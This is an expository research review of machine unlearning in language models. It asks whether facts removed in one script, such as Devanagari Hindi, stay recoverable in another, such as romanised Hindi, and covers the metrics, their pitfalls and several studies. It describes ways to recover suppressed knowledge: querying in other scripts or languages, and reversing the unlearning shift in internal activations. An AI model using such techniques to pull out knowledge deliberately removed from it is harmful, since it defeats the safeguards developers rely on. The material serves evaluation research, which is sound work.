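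Ebing and colleagues also trained multilingual models on all six languages and found no sign that accidental overlaps in spelling caused confusion. The romanised version averaged 75.8 and the native-script version 76.9, with the largest losses again in Chinese and Japanese.

These losses are consistent with the absence of latent romanisation in Chinese, but they are only a few points and come from models that read romanised text rather than models that write characters. They also don't show whether the absence is due to the type of script or to the large amount of Chinese in training data.

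Japanese and Russian could help separate the two explanations. Japanese combines Chinese characters with kana, which spell out sounds. If the type of script matters, latent romanisation should be common in words written in kana and rare in words written in Chinese characters. If the amount of training text matters, latent romanisation should be rare in both, and also in Russian, which has an alphabet and plenty of text online.

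None of these pretraining studies looked for romanised words inside a model that had learned native scripts, and Zhang and colleagues leave internal representations to future work. Applying the logit lens to their native-script models would show whether latent romanisation appears without a training mix dominated by English. To test the role of typed text, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their mostly English data includes romanised Hindi, then count how often pieces of "darwaza" appear in each. If the pieces were just as common without romanised Hindi, English and shared names would be enough to produce them.

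## How does a romanised prompt test whether something was removed?

To test whether unlearning in Devanagari also works in Latin letters, a researcher needs facts that appear in the model's training data only where the researcher put them. Real people and famous books are unsuitable because the web may mention them in many languages and spellings. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. One invented fact is that the author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction.

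The researcher first trains a model on all 4,000 questions and answers. In the original study, five passes raised Llama-2-7B's word overlap with the right answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The researcher then picks a forget set, which in TOFU covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and trains a second copy of the original model on the other authors only. This retain-only model shows how a model answers without having been trained on the forgotten authors. Training it takes little compute, because the model learns the facts during fine-tuning and nobody has to repeat the pretraining.

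In a script-split test, the researcher translates the questions and answers into Hindi, writes them in both Devanagari and Latin letters, and checks that the fine-tuned model knows the facts in both scripts. The researcher then runs unlearning on one copy of the model in Devanagari and on another in Latin letters, and asks each copy the questions in both scripts.

| Unlearning text | Questions in Devanagari | Questions in Latin letters |
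|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | same script | crossed |
| Latin letters | crossed | same script |

If the model still gives the answer in the crossed cells, the training has only blocked one written form.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, filled all four cells for both Hindi and Chinese, using translated and romanised versions of TOFU. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, mainly compared languages, using invented facts in 174 combinations of language and script. They also ran a smaller test on the two forms of Hindi.

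### How much of the fact is left

The simplest measurement is the likelihood of the right answer. The program gives the model the question, followed by the right answer one token at a time, and records the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. The product of these probabilities shrinks as answers get longer, so Maini and colleagues take its nth root, where n is the number of tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 have a product of 0.27, and the cube root of that is about 0.65.

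This score isn't comparable between scripts. Suppose a model gives the first token of "darwaza" a probability of 0.1 and is certain of the rest. The score is 0.46 if the word takes three tokens in Latin letters and 0.72 if it takes seven in Devanagari, although the model is equally unsure of the word in both scripts.

Skow and colleagues therefore compare each likelihood with two others for the same question and answer, one from the model before unlearning (FT, for fine-tuned) and one from the retain-only model (O, for oracle). With $p_U$ for the unlearned model, the residual access is:

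$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

In an invented example, the right answer has a likelihood of 0.90 in the fine-tuned model and 0.10 in the retain-only model, so fine-tuning added 0.80. The retain-only likelihood is above zero because answers often repeat parts of the question and some guesses are right. After unlearning in Devanagari, the likelihood for the Devanagari question is 0.12, so $R$ is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, and almost none of the gain from fine-tuning is left. If the romanised question still gives a likelihood of 0.80, $R$ is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875, and most of what the model learned is still accessible.

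$R$ can also be negative. A likelihood of 0.02 would give −0.1, meaning the model gives the right answer a lower likelihood than a model that never learned it. Averaging $R$ across facts can hide knowledge that remains. Scores of 0.4 and −0.4 average to zero, the score for perfect forgetting, although the first fact is still partly accessible.

### Comparing matched and crossed scripts

Skow and colleagues summarise the four cells of their Hindi test in one number, which they call the matched-form advantage. It uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the answer, which goes up as the answer becomes less likely. Let $\Delta_{DL}$ be the rise in NLL after unlearning in Devanagari (D) and testing in Latin letters (L), and likewise for the other cells. The matched-form contrast is:

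$$C = \frac{\Delta_{DD} + \Delta_{LL}}{2} - \frac{\Delta_{DL} + \Delta_{LD}}{2}$$

A positive $C$ means that unlearning suppresses the answer more in the script used for training than in the other script. Each average includes each script once for training and once for testing, which rules out some other explanations. For example, if unlearning in Devanagari were stronger overall and added 1 to both of its cells, each average would rise by 0.5 and $C$ would stay the same.

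Suppose the likelihood falls from 0.90 to 0.12 in both same-script cells and to 0.80 in both crossed cells. The contrast is then the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.12, or about 1.9. If unlearning continues until the likelihood is 0.001 in the same-script cells and 0.10 in the crossed cells, the contrast grows to 4.6. Yet the crossed cells have now reached the retain-only level, so the measure of residual access shows no leakage. A large contrast therefore shows that the effect of unlearning depends on the script, but residual access in the crossed cells is also needed to show that the fact has survived.

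### Forget quality

TOFU's own score asks whether the unlearned model can be told apart from the retain-only one. It starts with the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with a reworded version of the right answer. Here $\tilde{a}$ is the reworded answer, the $\hat{a}_i$ are five wrong ones, and $p$ is the likelihood adjusted for length:

$$T = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p(\hat{a}_i)}{p(\tilde{a})}$$

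For the question about Carmen Montenegro, one wrong answer is that her primary genre is romance. A model that remembers her might give the wrong answers an average of 0.15 and the right one 0.60, for a ratio of 0.25. A model that has never met her should find them about equally likely, with a ratio near 1. (These likelihoods are invented.)

Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio for every question in the forget set with each model, then compare the two sets using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. A value above 0.05 means the test can't reliably tell the models apart. Before any unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ with 20 authors in the forget set.

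Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the result depends heavily on the number of questions. With 2 authors (40 questions), a gap of 0.2 between the distributions gives a p-value of about 0.4, which easily passes the test. With 20 authors (400 questions), the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002.

The score also depends on how the answers are worded. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn 1% of TOFU. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited answers it was meant to forget word for word. When they scored the original answers instead of the reworded ones, the logarithm was −31.05. Even −5.03 clearly fails the 0.05 threshold, so the improvement was misleading but did not produce a false pass.

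Another of their results is closer to a false pass. Inverted hinge loss reached nearly the best possible forget quality on the 20-author set and kept most of the model's general ability. But when asked about the profession of one invented author's father, the model just repeated the word "the", whereas retain-only models guess a plausible job, such as dermatologist or photographer. Cho and colleagues propose sampling answers from the unlearned model and a retain-only model, then measuring the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. On this measure, none of the five methods they tested brought the two models nearly as close as two retain-only models trained with different random seeds.

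*OpenUnlearning* (2025) proposed two checks for unlearning scores: whether they separate models that have seen the data from models that haven't, and whether they remain reliable when someone compresses or retrains the model. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied these checks to 20 scores. The truth ratio got 0.947 out of 1 on the first check. On the second, it got 0.996 for compression but only 0.234 for retraining, which suggests that the ratio can indicate successful unlearning while the knowledge is still easy to bring back.

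Lizzo and Heck use forget quality for their script tests, with a stricter threshold of 0.1. They probably compare each model with the retain-only model, as TOFU does, although they describe a comparison with the original model. If that description were right, a high p-value would mean that unlearning had changed nothing, and the models before unlearning would have a p-value of 1 because they would be compared with themselves. Their tables give those models p-values as low as 10⁻²⁴.

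### What makes the test fair

A model that never knew the romanised answer will look as though it has forgotten it. This is a risk with small models, since Llama-3.2-1B can barely translate romanised Hindi. Weak initial knowledge also distorts residual access, $R$. If fine-tuning raised the likelihood only from 0.10 to 0.12 and unlearning left it at 0.11, $R$ would be 0.5, based on a difference of 0.01. Skow and colleagues calculate residual access for an individual language only if its fine-tuned likelihood is at least 0.10 and exceeds the retain-only likelihood by at least 0.05. In their romanised Hindi example, the right answer had a likelihood of 0.538 before unlearning, against 0.984 for the same question in Devanagari, so the model knew the fact in both forms but less well in romanised Hindi.

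Unlearning must also go equally far in each run. A method will seem to leak if it stops early, and will seem to forget in every script if it wrecks the model. In their main experiments, Skow and colleagues save the model at short intervals and use the first version that has lost at least 95% of what fine-tuning added, averaged across the languages used for unlearning, and at least 90% in each of them. In the invented example above, that means stopping as soon as the likelihood of the Devanagari answer falls to 0.14. Their Hindi test instead gives every run 100 training updates, so differences between methods may partly reflect how far unlearning went in each run.

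A test needs to vary the scripts of the question and the answer separately, because if both change together, a failure could mean either that the model didn't recognise the question or that it couldn't spell the answer. The distinction matters across languages. When Skow and colleagues taught models facts in one language, the likelihood of the right answer rose by an average of 0.82 in that language. It rose by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when the answer was too. Two scripts for the question and two for the answer give four combinations for unlearning and four for testing, or 16 pairings in all. No study has tested every pairing. The Hindi test by Skow and colleagues kept every answer in Devanagari, so it can't show whether a model that has stopped writing an answer in Devanagari would still write it in Latin letters.

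Names need the same care. A question about an invented author has to name the author. If the Devanagari version keeps that name in Latin letters, the two versions share their most important tokens, and forgetting could carry over from one to the other through the name alone.

The choice of romanisation also matters, because the internal units tied to romanised Hindi differ even between spellings with and without diacritics. The example from Skow and colleagues uses a formal scheme and begins "Mujhē batāiē ki Kālkidān Aberā", but someone typing on a phone would more likely write "Mujhe bataiye ki Kalkidan Abera". Lizzo and Heck also used standard schemes. A model may have seen far more of the everyday kind, so a fair test should include both. It should try several everyday spellings, because a person looking for the fact needs only one that works.

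Finally, the test needs two controls. The first is a reworded question in the same script, because unlearning can be fragile to any change of wording. After unlearning in English, the right answer to a question about one author's name had a likelihood of 0.827 under one phrasing and 0.621 under another. A script effect means little unless it is larger than such differences. The second is a set of questions about the remaining authors, in both scripts, to check that the model hasn't lost the ability to read romanised Hindi.

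### When the scoring goes wrong

Likelihoods cover only the answers the researcher thought to score. To see what a model writes, the researcher has to let it answer freely, but common scoring programs handle a change of script badly.

Language identifiers are one example. Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, converted text in Russian, Serbian and other languages from Cyrillic to Latin letters and ran four widely used identifiers on it. All four were almost perfect on the original text. On the converted text, FastText, OpenLID and GlotLID scored zero for every language. GCLD3 scored F1 of 0.76 for Russian and 0.68 for Bulgarian with English-style spelling, but it failed on Macedonian and Serbian and did badly on Russian with Czech-style spelling. All four scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic script. They didn't test romanised Hindi, which is more common online and may be easier to identify.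 But these programs always name some language, so if one can't recognise romanised Hindi, it will label a leaked answer as another language, and a researcher who counts only answers labelled Hindi will miss it.

Word-overlap scoring fails in a similar way. The usual score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer. A Devanagari reference and a romanised answer have no words in common, so a correct answer scores zero.

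Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, ran into this problem between languages. They taught Qwen2-7B facts about 40 invented people in five languages, then made it unlearn some of those facts in English only. The table shows the results for the forgotten facts. ChatGPT judged whether each answer contained the right information, regardless of language.

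| Language of question | Exact matches | Wrong-language score (0–100) | Right according to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| English | 0.00 | 100 | 0.43 |
| German | 0.00 | 100 | 0.43 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 96 | 0.64 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 100 | 0.36 |

The model replied in Chinese to nearly every question, often correctly, so exact matching made it appear to have forgotten everything outside Chinese. The problem was visible in the facts it was supposed to keep, which also scored close to zero on exact matches outside Chinese, although the judge found at least 90% of them.

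The third column is the N-Mix score, which Hwang and colleagues devised to detect such switches. It cuts an answer into overlapping fragments, or n-grams, and runs a language detector on each. If $S_n$ is the set of fragments of length $n$, then:

$$\text{N-Mix}(S_n) = 100 \times \frac{\text{fragments in } S_n \text{ not in the language of the question}}{\text{all fragments in } S_n}$$

The final score is the average for lengths 3 to 6. This works for Chinese answers to English questions, but it depends on the language detector, Lingua, which CHALIS did not include. If Lingua doesn't recognise romanised Hindi, a Hindi answer in Latin letters would score 100, as if it were in the wrong language. Checking the script separately is easier, since character codes show whether a letter is Devanagari or Latin.

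Overlap scores can also be too high. *REDaCT* (2026) found that refusals that repeat the author's name from the question score between 0.20 and 0.40 on ROUGE-L, although they reveal nothing. So in a script-split test, a refusal in Devanagari could score 0.3 while a correct answer in Latin letters scores zero. Converting the reference and the answer to plain Latin letters before comparing them would make it less common for correct answers to be scored too low. The comparison would have to allow for different spellings, so that "darvaza" counts as "darwaza".

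A judge that reads for meaning avoids most of these problems but makes mistakes of its own. Skow and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, and its verdicts matched a person's on 82% of 192 facts. The model was good at spotting complete leaks, but the share of answers it marked as revealing at least part of a fact was 11 percentage points lower than the person's. Two AI judges had disagreed on half of the sample, so it was harder than usual. The paper gives no separate figure for romanised answers, and a judge that reads romanised Hindi less well than Devanagari would miss more leaks in the romanised answers, which matter most here.

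## Does forgetting in one script carry over to the other?

Skow and colleagues took a model that could answer which genre Kalkidan Abera, an invented author, writes in, and ran unlearning on it with questions in romanised Hindi. The likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the romanised question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Devanagari.

The answer was in Devanagari both times, so its tokens were identical. After unlearning, the model could still write the answer, but not in response to the romanised question. Unlearning also suppressed the answer more than forgetting requires. Much of an answer like this is the author's name and ordinary Hindi grammar, so a model that had never learned the fact would probably still give the answer a likelihood well above 0.001.

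### What the 16 runs measured

The example illustrates a larger test of 318 facts about 20 authors. Skow and colleagues made 16 runs, covering two model families, two random seeds, both forms of the question and two unlearning methods, SimNPO and RMU. SimNPO trains a model to give the unwanted answers a low likelihood. RMU pushes the model's internal states for the unwanted questions away from their usual values.

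Suppression was stronger when the unlearning and test questions were in the same script. This matched-form advantage was 6.05 for SimNPO (95% interval 5.83 to 6.27) and 8.26 for RMU (7.66 to 8.80). The intervals come from resampling the 20 authors, so they don't cover variation between models or seeds.

The paper gives these figures in units of negative log-likelihood, but it is unclear whether they are averages per token or totals for the whole answer. If they are averages, 6.05 means that unlearning cut the answer's length-adjusted likelihood about 420 times more in the matching script than in the other one, and the factor for RMU is about 3,900. If 6.05 were a total for a 40-token answer, it would come to only 0.15 per token, and the length-adjusted likelihood in the matching script would end up just 14% lower.

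The per-token reading is much more likely. In the Abera example, the length-adjusted likelihoods differ by at least 6.26 between the two scripts, which is close to the SimNPO average. Summed over 40 tokens, that difference would be about 250, an extreme outlier. Skow and colleagues also average over answer tokens elsewhere in the paper.

The advantage averages the two directions, so it can't show whether both leaked. Suppose unlearning raised the negative log-likelihood by 12 in three of the four cells, but didn't change it when the unlearning questions were romanised and the test questions were in Devanagari. The advantage would be (12 + 12)/2 − (12 + 0)/2, or 6, even though unlearning in Devanagari had carried over completely. Skow and colleagues write that removal was weak in both directions, but they don't report separate figures. The Abera example remains the only published case that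 shows how much of a fact was left.

### The wider test across languages

Skow and colleagues' main benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script. They trained 81 models on the facts, each in a single language, and applied three unlearning methods in that language. The third method, GradDiff, trains the model to get the unwanted answers wrong while continuing to train it on the others. The table shows the percentage of the learned advantage that each method removed. A figure above 100 means that the answer became less likely than in the retain-only model.

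| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the same language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
| Removed with only the question in another language | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Removed with question and answer in another language | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
| Share of other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0 | 71.1 | 18.0 |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2 | 26.2 | 75.4 |

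After SimNPO or RMU, about 9% of the access remained when the question was in a different language and the answer was still in the original one. That is surprising given the Hindi example, where nearly all of it remained when the question about Abera was in a different script of the same language.

A mismatch between the script used for learning and the script used for unlearning may explain this. In the benchmark, the researchers always unlearned facts in the language in which the model had learned them. In the Hindi example, the starting likelihoods of 0.984 and 0.538 suggest that the model had learned the fact in Devanagari and that it had only carried over to Latin letters. If so, unlearning targeted the weaker Latin-script form and not the stronger Devanagari one.

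Forgetting also carries over less when a model has learned a fact in several languages. Skow and colleagues taught other models the same facts in six languages at once, then used SimNPO to unlearn them in one. On average, 72% to 88% of the access remained in the other five, compared with about 18% for models taught in one language. If scripts behave like languages in this respect, a fact learned in both Devanagari and Latin letters will be harder to remove by unlearning it in either script alone. Developers create this situation when they add romanised copies of their Hindi documents to the training data.

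RMU was weakest in Russian more often than in any other language. Russian kept the largest share of the learned access in 27 of the 70 models in this comparison, followed by English in 10. With the other methods, Russian was the worst language much less often, in three models for SimNPO and four for GradDiff.

Cyrillic alone is unlikely to be the reason. The benchmark has ten other languages in Cyrillic, and none is among the five languages where RMU is most often weakest. But the count records only the worst language for each model, so Bulgarian or Ukrainian could have been close behind Russian every time. The benchmark also includes a few languages in two scripts, such as Standard Arabic in Arabic and Latin letters, but the published tables don't compare the two forms. The wider results therefore can't separate the effect of changing the script from the effect of changing the language.

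### A method that carries over

Lizzo and Heck got a different result with UNLEARN, a method they had introduced earlier. It finds and removes directions in a model's weights that are tied to the unwanted facts. They applied it to 20 TOFU authors. The table shows forget quality, a p-value that must be above 0.1 to pass their test.

| Model | Unlearned in | Asked in English | Asked in native script | Asked in Latin letters |
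|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Hindi | English | 0.257 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| | Devanagari | 0.002 | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| | romanised Hindi | 0.112 | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Aya-23, Hindi | English | 0.315 | 0.040 | 0.149 |
| | Devanagari | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.156 |
| | romanised Hindi | 0.134 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Aya-23, Chinese | English | 0.315 | 0.046 | 0.153 |
| | Chinese characters | 0.0005 | 0.124 | 0.085 |
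| | pinyin | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.184 |

Before unlearning, all these values were below 10⁻¹¹. Afterwards, four of the six results for unlearning in one script of a language and testing in the other were above 0.1, and the remaining two were just below it. In Llama 3, unlearning in romanised Hindi worked as well for Devanagari questions as unlearning in Devanagari did.

P-values exaggerate small differences, so it helps to convert them back into the gap they measure. For two sets of $n$ truth ratios, the largest gap $D$ between the cumulative distributions is roughly:

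$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{n}}$$

If the test used all 400 questions about the 20 authors, Llama 3 started with a gap of about 0.31 on Devanagari questions, and unlearning in romanised Hindi reduced it to 0.08. The "failed" result of 0.090, from Devanagari to Latin letters, corresponds to a gap of 0.088, hardly different from 0.08. The largest gap left in the Llama 3 rows is 0.13, for English questions after unlearning in Devanagari.

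Unlearning in romanised Hindi carried over to English much better than unlearning in Devanagari did (a gap of 0.085). Lizzo and Heck conclude that Latin letters bring Hindi closer to English and that some part of a fact remains tied to its script. The author names in the questions could explain part of the gap, because they are probably spelled much the same in romanised Hindi as in English.

Some of the apparent forgetting may also be general damage to the model. A model that has become worse at reading pinyin distinguishes less well between right and wrong answers, which improves its forget quality. In the crossed tests, the score for general ability fell by 9% to 20% in Hindi and by 25% to 31% in Chinese, so the Hindi results are easier to interpret as forgetting.

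For Llama 4, the paper gives conflicting values for the most relevant figure, the forget quality when the model unlearns in romanised Hindi and is questioned in Devanagari. One table gives 0.285, which passes, and two others give about 0.085, which fails. The values differ by one digit, so one is probably a typo, and 0.085 looks more plausible. A value of 0.285 would mean that unlearning in romanised Hindi worked better for Devanagari questions than for romanised ones (0.267), and much better than unlearning in Devanagari itself (0.188). But if 0.085 is right, this kind of transfer got slightly weaker between Llama 3 and Llama 4, although Lizzo and Heck report that newer models generally did better. The corresponding gaps are 0.070 and 0.089, so the discrepancy affects whether the model passes more than how much it forgot.

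### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the method. Lizzo and Heck used only UNLEARN in their script tests, which removes directions from a model's weights. Skow and colleagues used SimNPO and RMU, which train the model on particular questions.

Lizzo and Heck tested NPO, a close relative of SimNPO, across languages. After unlearning in English, Llama 3's forget quality in Spanish was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, no better than before. Forget quality is a p-value from comparing the model with one trained only on the retain data, and it can be low either because the model kept all the information or because it stopped working. The low score may therefore not show complete leakage, since the model's general ability in Spanish also fell from 0.59 to 0.09.

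Skow and colleagues romanised only the question, while Lizzo and Heck romanised the answer as well. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Lizzo and Heck found good transfer even though changing both should make it harder for forgetting to spread. In the 174-way benchmark, SimNPO removed 91% when only the question changed language and 82% when both did.

The choice of score may matter more. Skow and colleagues measured the likelihood of the right answer, while Lizzo and Heck compared right answers with wrong ones. If unlearning in Latin letters left the Devanagari answer at a likelihood of 0.9 but raised the wrong answers to the same level, Lizzo and Heck's score would show perfect forgetting and Skow and colleagues' score would show almost none. Such an extreme case is improbable, but Cho and colleagues found a model that recited supposedly forgotten answers word for word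 after its forget quality had improved by many orders of magnitude. Neither Skow and colleagues nor Lizzo and Heck report what their models wrote when asked in the other script about a forgotten fact.

The romanisation scheme is a weaker explanation. If Lizzo and Heck's unnamed schemes left out the diacritics in Skow and colleagues' example, Lizzo and Heck's romanised text would have shared more tokens with English. That might help transfer between romanised Hindi and English, but it is less clear why it would help transfer between romanised Hindi and Devanagari.

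An experiment could settle this by running UNLEARN and SimNPO on the same model and Hindi facts, then reporting both scores for all four script combinations.

### Do languages that share a script forget together?

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) chose five languages for *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* to separate the effects of script and ancestry. German shares both with English. Turkish uses the Latin script but is unrelated to English, Russian is related but uses Cyrillic, and Chinese shares neither. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in one language, then trained it in each of the five to answer questions about two authors with some version of "I don't know". A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it meant the same as the correct one.

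The table shows the change in score when the researchers asked in the language in which the model had learned the facts.

| Learned and asked in | Score before | Unlearned in English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
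| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning in English had a large effect on German and Turkish, a small one on Russian and none on Chinese. The Turkish result complicates the explanation that unlearning in a weaker form leaves the stronger form alone. The model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by more than half.

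Models taught the facts in three languages allow a better comparison, because their scores start high in all three. In a model taught in English, German and Russian, unlearning in English cut the German score by 47 points and the Russian score by 10. In one taught in English, Chinese and Turkish, unlearning in English cut the Turkish score by 49 points and the Chinese score by 10. Unlearning in other languages followed the same pattern. In a model taught in Turkish, English and German, unlearning in Turkish cut the English score by 43 points and the German score by 33. Unlearning in Russian cut the English score by only 14 points and the German score by 10, although Russian is related to both languages and Turkish to neither.

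Xiang and colleagues conclude that language family and script both matter, but the evidence for script is considerably stronger. Their case for family rests partly on English affecting Russian more than Chinese. However, in a model taught in English, Chinese and Russian, Russian fell 4 points and Chinese fell 9, with overlapping margins of error.

In Skow and colleagues' six-language models, forgetting also carried over more when all the languages shared a script, but the difference was smaller. One set of languages used only Latin script, and the other combined English and Spanish with Arabic, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. After unlearning in three of the six languages, the other three kept on average 25% to 35% of the access in the Latin-script set and 41% to 54% in the mixed set. After unlearning in just one, the ranges overlapped, at 72% to 85% for the Latin-script set and 79% to 86%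 for the mixed set. The sets also differ in which languages they contain, so script may not be the only cause.

Names could again explain part of the effect. German and Turkish translations can keep an author's name as it appears in English, while Russian and Chinese translations usually respell it. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions in ten languages that keeps every personal name in its original Latin spelling, even in Bengali and Russian. Running the same test with and without respelled names would show how much of the forgetting spreads through the name itself.

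Xiang and colleagues' results make it plausible that a shared script helps forgetting to spread. But none of the five languages in their study appears in two scripts, so the results can't show what happens when only the script changes. Serbian would be a good language for testing this.

### A low leakage rate

One recent result seems to suggest that forgetting carries over easily. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B in English, then translated the 40 questions about the forgotten authors into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% for German, 5% for Spanish, 2.5% to 5% for French, 2.5% for Chinese, and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

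Gupta and colleagues counted an answer as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, was above 0.3. They translated the questions but didn't specify the language of the reference answers. If these stayed in English, a correct answer written entirely in Devanagari would score zero. But the false German answer "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti ist weiblich" ("is female") would score about 0.5 and count as a leak, because it shares the three words of the name with the reference "Author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male."

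If the researchers did translate the references, the result depends on how their program splits text into words. A program that keeps only the letters a to z and digits would reduce a Devanagari answer to nothing. One that splits text at spaces would work for Hindi and Arabic but not as well for Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The paper doesn't describe this step, so the three zeros could mean that nothing leaked or that the score couldn't detect a leak. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the 0.3 threshold against human judgement. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, ROUGE-L matched human raters' judgements on 62% to 68% of answers, while GPT-5 matched them on 94% to 96%.

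Low leakage may also have little to do with unlearning, since a model can't leak an answer in Hindi if it never knew the answer in Hindi. The model had learned the facts in English, and Gupta and colleagues report no leakage rate for the translated questions before unlearning. Skow and colleagues taught the same Llama model facts in one language and found that the answer's likelihood rose by an average of only 0.03 when both the question and the answer were in another language.

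The scoring in *Knowledge Beyond Language* would handle different scripts better. It translates each answer and its reference into English, then uses another model to check whether they mean the same thing. Its persistence score for two languages is the share of facts forgotten in the first that the tested model still answers correctly in the second. The same calculation works for scripts. If a model fails on 300 facts in romanised Hindi but still answers 240 of them correctly in Devanagari, the score is 0.8. Romanised answers might need converting to Devanagari before translation, because a translation program may not handle them reliably.

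### Facts and habits

All these tests concern facts about invented people. Lizzo and Heck caution that conversational norms, procedures and reasoning may be stored differently, so their results may not apply to behaviour.

Xiang and colleagues' unlearning method trains a kind of habit in the model, which learns to reply "I don't know" to certain questions. This habit spread unevenly between languages. But it was tied to questions about two named authors, and the score measured whether the fact was gone, not how often the model gave the new reply.

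To test a more general habit, a researcher could train a model to end every Hindi answer with a proverb, in both Devanagari and romanised text, then train the habit away using only Devanagari examples and count the proverbs in romanised answers. No author's name would link the two scripts, so the model would have to learn from the examples whether the change applied to all Hindi or only to Hindi in Devanagari, but examples in one script wouldn't distinguish between the two.

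## Why does removed knowledge survive in another script, and what removes it?

To answer a question about an author, a model has to recognise the author, retrieve the fact and put it into words. Unlearning can stop the answer at any of these steps. Erasure destroys the stored fact, while suppression only blocks the path from the fact to the answer, so the model may still reveal the fact if the question or answer takes a different form. The main explanation for leakage between languages and scripts is that many unlearning methods only suppress facts.

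### Signs that the fact is still there

Xiang and colleagues recorded Qwen2.5-7B's internal state at the end of each question about the forgotten authors, before and after unlearning. The two states pointed in almost the same direction through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and separated sharply only in the later ones. In the early and middle layers, a question and its translation also stayed about as similar as they had been before unlearning. Chinese was a partial exception, with a larger shift around layers 8 to 18. The researchers conclude that unlearning left the representation that languages share mostly intact and changed how the late layers turn it into words.

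Another of their experiments shows that a model can hold a fact it doesn't express. A model that had learned the facts in English scored only 11 out of 100 on German questions about the authors it would later be made to forget. Telling it to answer them in English raised its score by 61 points, so it could evidently find the facts from a German question but not state them in German.

The layer analysis is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only the last token of the question. A model may retrieve a fact earlier in the text, for example at the author's name, and the analysis would miss damage there until attention carried the result to the last token. Each layer also adds to a running sum, so small changes in many early layers could add up to a large difference later. Xiang and colleagues also treat the unlearned model's distance from the untaught model as a sign that the knowledge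 remains. But the unlearned model was still meant to know 198 of the 200 authors, so it should differ from the untaught one even if forgetting was perfect. The right comparison would have been a retain-only model, taught just those 198 authors.

Their reversal experiment is more convincing. They used English questions about other authors to estimate the direction in which unlearning shifts the model's internal state, then counteracted that shift in the unlearned model. This restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. Random shifts of the same size restored much less. Because the direction came from questions about other authors, it couldn't have supplied the missing answers, so they must still have been in the model's weights. The English direction also restored answers in the other four languages, so at least part of the block is common to all five.

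Both percentages are upper limits, because the researchers picked the strength that worked best on the forgotten facts. The test also needs access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted chatbot don't have. The main unlearning method trained the model to reply "I don't know", which makes suppression likely, but the researchers saw the same pattern with two methods that lower the probability of the right answer without teaching a refusal.

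### What latent romanisation would predict

In Llama-2 7B, pieces of "darwaza" appear between layers 20 and 29 of 32, shortly before the model outputs दरवाज़ा. No study has shown that the output depends on these pieces. If it does, the effect of a block on the answer should depend on where the block is applied. This prediction is an inference from the logit-lens results, and no study has tested it directly.

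| Position of the block | Answer in Devanagari | Answer in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the romanised stage | stopped | stopped |
| After the romanised stage | stopped | survives |

Confirming the table's predictions wouldn't prove much, because simpler assumptions also predict both rows. An early block would stop the answers in both scripts even if the scripts shared only a concept. A late block on Devanagari tokens would leave Latin tokens unaffected even if the romanised pieces were a by-product.

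A more distinctive prediction is that unlearning in Latin letters should affect Devanagari answers more than unlearning in Devanagari affects romanised answers. The model would go through the romanised stage to produce a Devanagari answer, but wouldn't need a Devanagari stage to produce a romanised one.

Lizzo and Heck's results lean this way for Hindi in Llama 3 and Aya-23, and for Chinese in Aya-23 and Mistral's Magistral. But the differences are tiny. Converting the p-values to gaps between the distributions of truth ratios gives less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Chinese results also lean this way even though Saji and colleagues found almost no latent romanisation in Chinese. For Hindi in Llama 4, the direction depends on which of two conflicting figures in Lizzo and Heck's paper is right.

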